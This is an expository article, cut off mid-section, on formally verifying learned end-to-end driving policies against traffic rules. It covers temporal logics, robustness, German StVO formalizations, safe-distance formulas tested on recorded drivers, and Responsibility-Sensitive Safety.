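# Verifying Learned End-to-End Policies Against Formally Specified Codes of Conduct

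## What it means to check a driving policy against a rule

Traffic rules apply to automated vehicles as well as to people. To check whether a vehicle follows them, engineers can use formal methods, a branch of computer science in which they write requirements in mathematical logic and then test or prove that a system meets them. These methods developed around digital circuits and computer programs written by people. Many recent vehicles instead use a neural network to make driving decisions. The network is a large collection of numerical weights adjusted by training on recorded driving, and no single weight corresponds to a rule. Most work on checking such networks against a code of conduct concerns driving, because researchers have formalized traffic law further than any other code.

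### Rules in code and rules in weights

Engineers have traditionally built automated driving systems as modular pipelines, with separate programs for perceiving the surroundings, predicting how others will move, planning a path and controlling the car. An inspector can find traffic rules in such a system by reading its code. Autoware's *Traffic Light* describes a module in an open-source driving system that uses explicit rules to decide whether the vehicle may enter an intersection, and plans a stop if it may not. *Lanelet2 Traffic Rules*, from the Robot Operating System (ROS) project, describes a library that organizes rules by country. For example, a program can select Germany and "vehicle", then call one function to get the speed limit on a stretch of lane and another to check whether the vehicle may drive there.

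An end-to-end policy is a learned function from raw observations to actions, with no hand-written rules in between. Tesla uses one in production. It replaced its hand-written driving commands with a fully end-to-end network, first in the city and then, at the end of September 2024, on highways (Fortune, 2025). The trade publication OODA Loop put the replaced C++ code at over 300,000 lines and used stop signs as an example. The older software might contain an instruction to stop a certain distance from the sign and look around. The network instead learned from video of good drivers at stop signs, and nobody can locate the stopping distance in its weights.

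Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end when training optimizes the whole mapping from inputs to driving output, even if the network builds a map of the scene or a list of objects along the way. Some networks output steering and throttle directly, while others output a planned trajectory that a separate controller follows. The type of output matters for checking because a program can compare a planned trajectory with lane boundaries and speed limits before the car moves, whereas the effect of a steering command depends on the vehicle's state.

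Readable code is a smaller advantage than it may appear. According to Autoware's documentation, the traffic-light module depends greatly on accurate detection. If the detector misses a red light, the code never applies the stopping rule, and the car drives through even though the rule is correct. Whether the system is hand-written or learned, somebody still has to examine what the car does.

### The closed loop

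A traffic rule concerns speeds, distances and positions over time, whereas a neural network receives images and returns commands, such as braking. The car's speed two seconds later also depends on its load, its brakes and how wet the road is. The new speed and position change the next camera image, which changes the next command, forming a closed loop. Running this loop produces a trace, the sequence of states that the system passes through. A specification is a formula that separates allowed traces from forbidden ones.

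*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) frames the verification of a learned policy as checking whether a neural-network controller, starting from a given set of states in some environment, will generate only trajectories that satisfy the specification. The answer can change with the environment even when the network's weights stay the same. Suppose the speed limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h at a sign, and a policy brakes as soon as the sign is legible. The car may well comply on a straight road but break the limit after a bend, where the sign comes into view late.

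An open-loop test runs the policy on a recorded drive and compares its proposed path with the path the human driver took. The policy's output doesn't change the recording, so a small steering error has no effect on the next image. On the road, the same error would move the car towards the edge of its lane, into situations that are rare in the training data, where further errors are more likely. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound into off-route driving or collisions, and they regard open-loop distance scores as limited evidence of safe driving. Closed-loop simulation captures this compounding, but simulators differ from real roads in ways that can also mislead.

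### Temporal logic

Specifications start from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a single state, such as "the light is red" or "the speed is at most 13.9 m/s". Temporal logic combines predicates with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators over time:

- *always* p (written G) holds if p is true at every moment from now on;
- *eventually* p (F) holds if p is true at some moment from now on;
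- p *until* q (U) holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true up to then.

The main logics differ in how they treat time and numbers. Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) deals only with the order of events, so a car satisfies "eventually stop" however long it takes to stop. Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) adds time limits to LTL's operators. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, has predicates that compare continuously varying quantities, such as speed, with thresholds. The examples below come from a survey by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, which found STL to be the preferred logic for such rules.

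| Logic | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | G(pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on sidewalk)) | Whenever a pedestrian is on the road, slow down until she reaches the sidewalk |
| MTL | slow down U[0,5] stop | Slow down and come to a stop within 5 seconds |
| STL | G[0,T](v(t) < v_max) | Keep the speed below the limit for the whole scenario of length T |

Translating an article of traffic law into even a short formula can require choosing what "until" means. Under the usual reading, the second event has to happen, so if the pedestrian stays in the road for good, the trace violates the LTL formula in the table, even though the car slowed down exactly as it should. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that variants of the operator differ on this point.

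### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how narrowly a rule was satisfied or broken. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units", although a little noise is enough to make one of them violate it. They therefore measure how large a disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes.

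Programs usually estimate this tolerance by working up through the formula from its predicates. The result is a single number, the robustness of the trace. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the rules:

- for a lower limit, "v is at least c", robustness is the signal minus the threshold, v − c;
- for an upper limit, "v is at most c", it is c − v;
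- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "always" the minimum over the time window;
- "or" takes the maximum of its parts, and "eventually" the maximum over the time window;
- "until" considers each moment at which the switch from p to q could happen, takes the lower of q's robustness at that moment and p's worst robustness so far, and keeps the best result.

Suppose the speed limit is 13.9 m/s, about 50 km/h, and a trace has three speed readings of 12.0, 13.5 and 14.2 m/s. The margin at each reading is the limit minus the speed, which gives 1.9, 0.4 and −0.3 m/s. The robustness of "always at most 13.9" is the smallest margin, −0.3, so the car broke the rule by 0.3 m/s at worst. The robustness of "eventually at most 13.9" is the largest margin, 1.9, so the same trace satisfies that rule comfortably.

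A positive number means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative number means that it violates it, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the number gives a margin for error. Bartocci and colleagues state that if a trace satisfies a formula with robustness 0.4, so does every trace that stays less than 0.4 away from it at every moment. If the drive had ended after the second reading, a speedometer error of less than 0.4 m/s could not have hidden a violation at either reading. Fainekos and Pappas also prove that the computed value never overstates how far a compliant trace can shift without violating the formula.

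Robustness has some drawbacks as a measure of driving. It takes the minimum over time, so a car that reaches a top speed of 14.2 m/s gets the same score whether it holds that speed for a second or an hour. Bartocci and colleagues list variants that average over time or account for shifts in timing. A formula that combines a speed limit with a minimum distance compares metres per second with metres, so the result means little until someone chooses a scale. Predicates with no numerical margin, such as "the light is red", receive plus or minus infinity. The rule "whenever the light is red, the car is stationary" is logically equivalent to "the light is not red, or the car is stationary", so its robustness is plus infinity on a drive with no red lights, even though the drive never tested whether the car would stop for one.

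In signal temporal logic (STL), "robustness" is a number, but in machine learning the word more often means resistance to disturbed or hostile inputs. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) calls the number the "STL satisfaction value" to distinguish it from another sense of "robustness".

### Safety and liveness

How much a recording can show depends on the kind of rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction between safety and liveness properties its standard form. A safety property prohibits some "bad thing". Any trace that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair the violation. The speed limit is a safety property, since after the reading of 14.2 m/s, driving slowly cannot raise the minimum above −0.3. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, and every finite trace can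 be extended into one that satisfies it. For example, an hour of waiting does not violate the rule "the car eventually leaves the intersection", because the car might still leave.

Adding a deadline makes "the car leaves the intersection" a safety property. If the rule allows 60 seconds and the car is still there at 61, it has broken the rule. This is a practical reason to prefer MTL and STL to plain LTL for driving. When every temporal operator in a formula has a finite time window, a long enough recording is always sufficient to determine whether the drive satisfied the formula.

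Safety in this technical sense differs from freedom from harm. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification, although a driver preparing for a left turn may properly leave the lane. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the speed limit, the red-light rule and the lane rule. A policy can therefore satisfy a code of conduct made only of prohibitions by not driving, so a useful code must also require some progress. Most of the papers that Mehdipour and colleagues survey nevertheless specify only safety.

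Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the rule "slow down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk" has a safety part, that the car must not stop slowing down before she gets there, and a liveness part, that she eventually gets there. The two parts need different proofs. For safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of cars still ahead in a queue.

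### Proof, falsification, monitoring and enforcement

**Proof**, or formal verification, covers every trace that the closed loop can produce from the chosen starting states. It requires a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and its conclusion may not hold on the road if the model is inaccurate. Some proofs for car-following assume that the car in front travels at constant speed, and Mehdipour and colleagues note that such proofs do not necessarily establish safety among human drivers. Proof is also hard to obtain. Bartocci and colleagues report that proving an STL formula for a system is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, so no algorithm can settle every case. For neural-network controllers, Manganaris and colleagues find that methods that compute all reachable states have mostly succeeded on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

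**Falsification** is the search for a single trace that violates the specification. It needs far fewer assumptions than proving compliance, and the search program can run the policy in a simulator as a black box. Robustness helps guide the search because a scenario with a margin of 0.4 m/s is closer to a violation than one with a margin of 1.9 m/s. Finding a violation shows that the system can break the rule, at least in the simulator. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the policy complies, since the program may never have tried a violating scenario.

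**Monitoring** evaluates one trace, either afterwards or while it is still growing. It is by far the easiest kind of check, and for STL the computing time grows linearly with the length of the recording. During the drive the trace is incomplete, so many monitors can return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false". Some return a range for the final robustness. In the speed example, the range after two readings has no lower end and an upper end of 0.4, because a later reading can lower the minimum but never raise it. After the third reading the upper end is −0.3, so the verdict is false whatever happens in the rest of the drive. The verdict applies only to that drive. Monitoring many drives gives a violation rate, which is an estimate for similar drives but doesn't guarantee that the next one will follow the rule.

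**Enforcement** changes the trace by blocking or replacing actions, and a component that does this is called a shield. In one design that Mehdipour and colleagues describe, an emergency controller surrounds the ordinary one and engages only if the ordinary controller takes an unsafe action. Any guarantee then applies to the two controllers together. The learned policy might attempt a violation every minute without the car committing one, and the same policy would have no guarantee without the emergency controller. A monitor can report a breach of the speed limit as it occurs, but to prevent the breach, a shield must predict where an action will lead, using a model of the road and other drivers that may be wrong.

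## Writing traffic law in temporal logic

Legislators write traffic rules for people and often leave them vague. Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), requires drivers to stay far enough behind the next vehicle to "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops", but doesn't specify a distance in metres. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, explain that courts need this latitude because they have to judge cases with incomplete evidence. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so a program could check a much more exact rule. The paper provides nine such rules for German motorways.

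### From statute to formula

Their method has four steps:

1. Extract the rule from legal sources. They used the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers.
2. Restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, including the situations in which it applies. Lawyers can check this wording without reading any logic.
3. Define the predicates and functions that the rule needs, such as "is in the same lane", in a form that other rules can reuse.
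4. Combine the predicates into a formula, here in MTL, that matches the sentence from step 2.

Much of the legal judgement goes into the second and third steps. Section 4(1), for example, also restricts when a driver may brake, so Maierhofer and colleagues split it into a rule about distance, R_G1, and a rule against braking abruptly without reason, R_G2. Somebody then has to decide how hard "abruptly" is. Their test used these values, among others:

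| Term | Definition in the test |
|---|---|
| Abrupt braking | Deceleration of more than 2 m/s² (with a vehicle ahead, 2 m/s² more than that vehicle's) |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Queue of vehicles | The same, at 60 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster | Less than 20 km/h faster |

The rule against passing on the right uses several of these terms. A car may not drive faster than the traffic in the lanes to its left, but if that traffic forms a queue, the car may go slightly faster. With the values above, a car may pass a 50 km/h queue at 65 km/h but not at 75 km/h.

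Some researchers have tried to automate the translation. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* lists TR2MTL, a 2024 framework that uses a large language model to turn traffic rules into MTL. A lawyer would presumably still have to check how the model translated words like "abruptly".

### The safe-distance rule

In words, R_G1 requires the ego vehicle, the one under examination, to keep enough distance from the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore it, which Maierhofer and colleagues set to three seconds. With slightly shortened names, the formula is:

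G( same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P ¬cut_in(o, ego) ) → safe_distance(ego, o) )

Here "o" stands for another vehicle, and a program evaluates the formula separately for every vehicle within sensor range. The part before the arrow limits the rule to vehicles that share a lane with the ego vehicle and whose rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper.

The remaining condition uses two operators about the past. O[0,3] ("once") is true if something held at some moment in the last three seconds, and P ("previously") is true if something held one step ago. A vehicle has just started to cut in if it is cutting in now but was not one step ago, so the condition means that this vehicle has not started to cut in during the last three seconds. A vehicle counts as cutting in while it occupies more than one lane, including one of the ego vehicle's, and points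 towards the ego vehicle's lane.

The allowance covers only the gap to the vehicle that cut in, so the ego vehicle must still keep its distance from all other vehicles. The three seconds start when the other vehicle first crosses the lane marking, so a slow lane change uses up part of them. The ego vehicle gets no allowance if it changes lanes itself and ends up close behind another vehicle. The three-second limit matches advice from BGN, a German accident-insurance body, which tells motorway drivers to restore the minimum distance within that time when another vehicle moves into their lane.

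The predicate "safe distance" contains the physics. Suppose the leading car brakes as hard as it can. At speed v_lead and deceleration a_lead, it travels v_lead²/(2a_lead) before it stops. The ego vehicle first continues at its old speed for a reaction time t_d, covering v_ego·t_d, and then needs v_ego²/(2a_ego) to stop. To avoid a collision, the gap has to exceed the difference:

d_safe = v_ego·t_d + v_ego²/(2a_ego) − v_lead²/(2a_lead)

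Maierhofer and colleagues used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and decelerations of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the ego vehicle travels 9 m while reacting and 45 m while braking, for a total of 54 m. The leader stops after 42.9 m. The safe distance is the difference, about 11.1 m, which the ego vehicle covers in less than 0.4 seconds at that speed.

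This formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. That is enough if the leader can brake harder than the follower, which Maierhofer and colleagues assume, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the leader drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the follower needs 45 m to stop and the leader needs 50 m, so the formula accepts a gap of 5 m. But the follower starts 10 m/s faster and reduces this difference by 6 m/s every second, so it would need to gain 8.3 m on the leader before their speeds matched, and it hits the leader while both are still moving.

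Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, had already dealt with this problem. They distinguished five cases according to where the following car stops and derived a separate distance for the case in which the cars could collide before stopping. They then used Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, to prove their distance checker sound and complete, meaning that it accepts a gap exactly when no collision follows under the assumed speeds, reaction time and braking. The proof doesn't show that a car on a real road can brake as hard as assumed. It also applies to exact real numbers, whereas their worked example used floating-point arithmetic.

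### How 11 metres compares with German practice

German courts also have to put numbers on section 4(1). According to Haufe's legal commentary *Sicherheitsabstand*, the usual rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in metres, or 54 m at 108 km/h. Courts have also held that the gap on a fast road must be at least the distance covered in 1.5 seconds, and they treat a gap of less than 0.8 seconds as endangering the car ahead. Penalties depend on how far the gap falls short of half the speedometer reading. The amounts below come from the national schedule of fines, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Bau und Stadtentwicklung's *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* (2013), as amended in August 2026.

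| Standard | Gap at 108 km/h |
|---|---|
| Half the speedometer reading | 54 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 45 m |
| R_G1 with a reaction time of 1 second | 32.1 m |
| €75 fine | below 27 m |
| Endangering distance (0.8 seconds) | below 24 m |
| €160 fine and one-month driving ban | below 16.2 m |
| R_G1 as tested | 11.1 m |
| €240 fine and two-month driving ban | below 10.8 m |

A driver who follows at 12 m therefore satisfies R_G1 but, if the police measure the gap, faces a €160 fine and a one-month driving ban.

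Most of the difference comes from the reaction time. At this speed, every tenth of a second adds 3 m. The absolute strength of the brakes matters little, because the two cars' braking distances nearly cancel. BGN's rule of thumb is that rain doubles the braking distance. If it does so for both cars, R_G1 requires 13.3 m instead of 11.1 m. A difference in braking between the two cars has a much larger effect. If the follower can brake at only 8 m/s² and the leader at 10.5 m/s², the required distance is 22.4 m.

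A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may be reasonable for a computer. Because automated vehicles react faster than people, Maierhofer and colleagues expect them to obey traffic rules without disturbing the traffic flow. But Germany's penalties for following too closely depend on speed and gap, not on the driver's reaction time, so a manufacturer that wants its cars to be lawful as well as physically safe would have to add a margin to the formula.

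R_G1 is stricter than German courts because it makes no exception for sudden braking by the car ahead, although it does make one for a lane change. Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 11.2 m and the leader brakes at full strength. After 0.3 seconds, just as the follower starts to brake, the gap has shrunk to 10.7 m and the leader has slowed to 26.9 m/s. The formula now requires a gap of 19.7 m, because it still allows 0.3 seconds for the follower to react, even though the follower is already braking. The follower will stop in time, but the trace violates R_G1. German courts would probably not blame the driver. Haufe reports that a short gap is culpable only if it was more than temporary, and that sudden braking or a lane change by the car ahead can excuse it.

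Being tailgated generally does not excuse a driver for following the car ahead too closely. In *Unbeachtlicher Einwand gegen Bußgeld wegen Unterschreitung des Sicherheitsabstands* (2024), Bavaria's highest regional court (BayObLG) rejected that defence where nobody ahead had braked suddenly or changed lanes unexpectedly.

Courts disagree about how long a shortfall must last to count as a violation. Haufe cites a decision from Hamm that requires at least three seconds or 140 m, others that require 150 to 200 m, and decisions from Koblenz and Oldenburg for which a brief shortfall is enough. MTL can express Hamm's time limit as G F[0,3] safe_distance, meaning that at every moment a safe gap must occur within the next three seconds. This formula would excuse both the cut-in and the sudden braking, but also a driver who repeatedly tailgates for just under three seconds.

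### Testing the rules on recorded drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance (R_G1) | 62.9% |
| No unnecessary braking (R_G2) | 94.9% |
| Speed limits (R_G3) | 77.9% |
| No impeding of traffic (R_G4) | 99.8% |
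| No passing on the right (R_I2) | 99.2% |
| No stopping, no turning or reversing, emergency lane (R_I1, R_I3, R_I4) | 100% each |
| All evaluated rules together | 36.6% |

Maierhofer and colleagues left out the ninth rule, about making room for vehicles that join from a ramp, because the recorded stretches had no ramps. The three perfect scores provide little information about drivers, since the relevant situations never occurred. They use these scores only as evidence that the formulas don't raise false alarms.

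Fewer than 2% of vehicles can have broken more than one rule, because the shares that broke each rule add up to 65.3% and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one. Drivers who followed too closely almost never drove too fast as well, probably because a driver stuck behind a slower vehicle has little chance to exceed the limit.

The gap that R_G1 requires grows quickly when the follower is faster than the leader. At 35 m/s behind a car doing 30 m/s, it is 28.9 m. Drivers can therefore violate the rule when they close in on a slower car before overtaking it or when their leader brakes, so the first row doesn't show that more than a third of German drivers follow at under 0.4 seconds. A single moment of violation also fails the whole recording. However, the recordings are short and the assumed reaction time is shorter than a human's, and both raise the compliance rate. The 62.9% therefore depends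 heavily on the parameters and doesn't measure the share of drivers whose following distance a court would find lawful.

The speed figure has similar problems. R_G3 combines the posted limit, the limit for the vehicle type, the speed at which the car can stop within its field of view, and the speed from which it can slow down comfortably for an upcoming limit. In the test, the last two were fixed at 180 km/h, so nearly all violations must concern posted limits or the 80 km/h limit for trucks. The formula has no tolerance, so a truck at 81 km/h violates it.

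### Overtaking and its exceptions

Earlier work used plain LTL, without time limits. Rizaldi and colleagues split formalization into two parts. "Codification" turns a legal sentence into a formula whose predicates keep their everyday names, and "concretisation" defines those predicates in terms of positions and speeds. They regard concretisation as the harder part.

They applied this to the StVO's paragraph on overtaking. A driver who changes to the left lane must not endanger those behind, must return to the right "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. After consulting case law, they read both "endanger" and "obstruct" as a failure to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind. A program detects the manoeuvre from four moments: the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back in its original lane.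 The first rule then becomes:

G( begin_overtaking → safe_distance_rear )

They expressed "as soon as possible" as a rule that the car starts to merge if and only if it has enough room to return. They tested their rules on a simulated manoeuvre in which a published motion planner overtook a car travelling at 11.1 m/s. The manoeuvre passed every rule except this one, because the planner waited until it had enough room but didn't return at the first instant it could. The trace passed once they dropped the "if" half, but this also removed the duty to return promptly. They note that a logic with durations would help, since it could allow a driver a few seconds to move back.

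Exceptions are another difficulty because the StVO spreads them over several paragraphs. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) write every rule as "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds". They find all exceptions to a rule and add their negations to its premise. For passing on the right, the conclusion forbids the sequence "behind, then to the right of, then in front of another car". The exceptions include dense traffic, acceleration lanes, lanes that diverge from the carriageway, and roads in built-up areas other than motorways.

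Court decisions changed some of these definitions. Rizaldi and colleagues treated overtaking as a lane change, a pass and a return, but Esterle and colleagues found rulings under which passing alone counts as overtaking. The StVO allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used it for cars too because they had no other figure. Sometimes the law itself made formalization difficult. For example, the rule that drivers merge in turn where a lane ends conflicts with the ordinary right of way.

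Esterle and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of one German and one Chinese merging scene, with a reaction time of one second. Vehicles lacked a safe distance to the car ahead about 8% of the time in the German scene and 4% in the Chinese one. In both scenes, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. These figures are shares of time and of lane changes, so they aren't comparable with the share of vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues report. Esterle and colleagues found many more distance violations than an earlier study by Rizaldi's group, and they attribute this to the reaction time, which the earlier study had set to zero.

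Recordings of human drivers also help find mistakes in the formulas. If nearly everyone breaks a rule, Esterle and colleagues suspect the formula first, and they revised several predicates based on their data.

### Right of way at intersections

Motorways are a simple case because they have no pedestrians, oncoming vehicles or crossing traffic. The same research group moved on to intersections in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022). They note that mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of German car accidents in 2019, slightly more than the 16.1% caused by short following distances.

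To decide who goes first, they assign each traffic sign a priority number for every direction in which a car might go:

| Sign | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road, or priority at the next intersection | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No sign, or the sign for "right before left" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Give way | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow (right turn allowed at a red light after stopping) | – | – | 0 |

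Each car gets a number based on its traffic sign and direction, and the car with the higher number has the right of way. A car going straight on the priority road (5) goes before one at a give-way sign (2). If the numbers are equal, the car coming from the right goes first, unless traffic lights regulate the intersection. If a supplementary sign shows that the priority road bends left at the intersection, a left turn gets 5 and the other directions get 4. A second number ranks the signs, so that the supplementary sign takes precedence over the general one on the same post.

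The StVO forbids endangering vehicles that have the right of way. Maierhofer and colleagues turn this into rules for the area where the two paths cross. The ego vehicle must not be in that area if the car with the right of way will arrive within the next second, and while there it must not make that car brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 m. If the other car gets there first, the ego vehicle must stay out until at least half a second after that car has left. A program checking a recording can look up where each car was a second later, but a car on the road has to predict this.

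The stop-sign rule shows how a formula can include a duration. If a car passes the stop line at a stop sign and no working traffic light applies, it must have earlier stood still for three continuous seconds with the line in front of it. At two intersections recorded in Germany, about 90% of vehicles complied. Maierhofer and colleagues consider this low, since most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Many of those that did rolled slowly over the line or stopped on it. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly because they stopped slightly too late.

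The paper leaves out a good deal of what happens at real intersections:

- pedestrians, cyclists and pedestrian crossings;
- buses and rail vehicles;
- signals from police officers;
- anything that blocks the ego vehicle's view;
- congestion, waiting inside the intersection, and behaviour on the approach to it.

Because of these gaps, a car could satisfy all five formulas and still drive past a police officer signalling it to stop, or fail to yield to a cyclist. None of the formulas contains a predicate for police officers or cyclists.

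### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead starts from collisions and derives rules from them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that test drives alone cannot establish safety. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

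No rule can guarantee that a car is never in an accident, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes an accident. It also aims for what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia", meaning that there are no accidents if every road user follows the rules. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into conditions that a program can check, with collision avoidance following as a theorem.

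RSS defines a safe distance lengthwise and another sideways, and a situation is dangerous only when both are too small. Two cars side by side in separate lanes are fine, as are two cars far apart in the same lane. When a situation becomes dangerous, the car owes a "proper response", which for a car following another means braking. If there is a collision, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the lengthwise distance, in slightly different notation, as:

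d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the response time. The formula resembles the one in R_G1 but also allows for the rear car accelerating at up to a during the response time. The rear car then brakes at b_min, the least braking it commits to, while the front car brakes at up to b_max. With the values from R_G1 and an acceleration of 5 m/s², two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of 16.0 m instead of 11.1 m. If the rear car commits to braking at only 5 m/s², they need 65.6 m, which is more than the 54 m given by halving the speedometer reading in km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these values to discussion with regulators.

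The collision-avoidance claim depends on these numbers being true limits. If the front car hits a parked truck, it stops far more abruptly than b_max allows, and the theorem no longer applies to the car behind. Perception must also be correct, or a separate argument must cover its errors, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attempt with redundant sensors. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves longitudinal safety for two cars driving in the same direction or towards each other in one lane, where both share the duty to brake if they are oncoming. These results hold for each situation in isolation, and Hasuo considers it an open question how far RSS has come towards a full safety proof.

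The original proposal states its rules as equations of motion. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that nobody can derive logical consequences from rules in that form, and restates them in a logic of obligation and permission. Others have used STL, which suits RSS because the rules set limits on distances and accelerations. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) encodes the rules for highway driving with separate time windows before and after the response time ρ. Simplified, the lengthwise rule requires that whenever a situation becomes dangerous:

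- from 0 to ρ, the ego vehicle accelerates by no more than a;
- from ρ onwards, it brakes by at least b_min until the distance is safe again.

These formulas constrain only the ego vehicle. The other cars in the tests move almost freely, so they can hit the ego vehicle even when it has not violated its specification.

In their paper on intersections, Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because its rules don't come from national law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do start from the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. But tort law mainly determines liability after harm has occurred, whereas a traffic code also forbids conduct that harms nobody. Of the motorway rules that Esterle and colleagues compare, RSS covers only safe distance and right of way. A car alone on a road could ignore the speed limit and every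 stop sign without violating RSS.

The objection is weaker for following distance. R_G1 cites section 4(1) of the StVO, but the StVO specifies neither R_G1's reaction time and braking values nor those of RSS. Engineers chose the values in both, and these values determine whether a given gap counts as lawful. Those in R_G1 permit a gap for which a German driver would lose their licence for a month.

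## Vague, conflicting and changing rules

The choice of reaction time alone made R_G1 differ from German practice on following distance. Formal rules can also depart from the law because a statute uses a vague word, two rules conflict, a formula contains an error, or the law varies between jurisdictions or changes over time.

### Vague terms

The StVO forbids motorists to drive so slowly that they impede traffic, but it doesn't specify a speed. In their motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues count a vehicle as impeding traffic if it has no slow vehicle ahead of it and drives at least 15 m/s below the speed it could be doing. For a car on a stretch without a speed limit, they set that speed at 36.66 m/s (132 km/h), so the car has to drive faster than 78 km/h. For a truck they use its own limit of 80 km/h, so it only has to exceed 26 km/h. A truck driving at 30 km/h on an empty motorway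 therefore satisfies the formula, though a court might well find that it impedes traffic. Lowering the threshold to 10 m/s would raise the two minimum speeds to 96 and 44 km/h. The statute gives no basis for choosing 15 m/s over 10, and the 99.8% compliance rate for this rule depends on that choice.

Even a word like "stopped" has to be defined by a speed threshold. Maierhofer and colleagues treat a vehicle as stationary below 0.01 m/s, whereas Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, use 0.1 m/s. A car creeping towards a stop line at 0.05 m/s has stopped under the second threshold but not the first.

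Some researchers take thresholds from the behaviour of human drivers. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a monitor whose developers examined hundreds of lane changes to find how far sideways a car typically moves before it interferes with others. Another group allows 5% above the speed limit, to match what the police tolerate. This approach suits words like "reasonable", which courts also interpret by looking at ordinary conduct, better than it suits speed limits. More than a fifth of the vehicles in the motorway recordings broke the speed rule, and a threshold fitted to those drivers would count some of them as compliant. A car that does 105 km/h in a 100 km/h zone is still speeding, even if the police tolerate it.

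### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose a broken-down car blocks the lane and a solid line separates that lane from the next. The ego vehicle cannot stay on its side of the line, avoid a collision and make progress all at once. A yes-or-no check of all three rules together rejects every option, including the one a sensible driver would choose.

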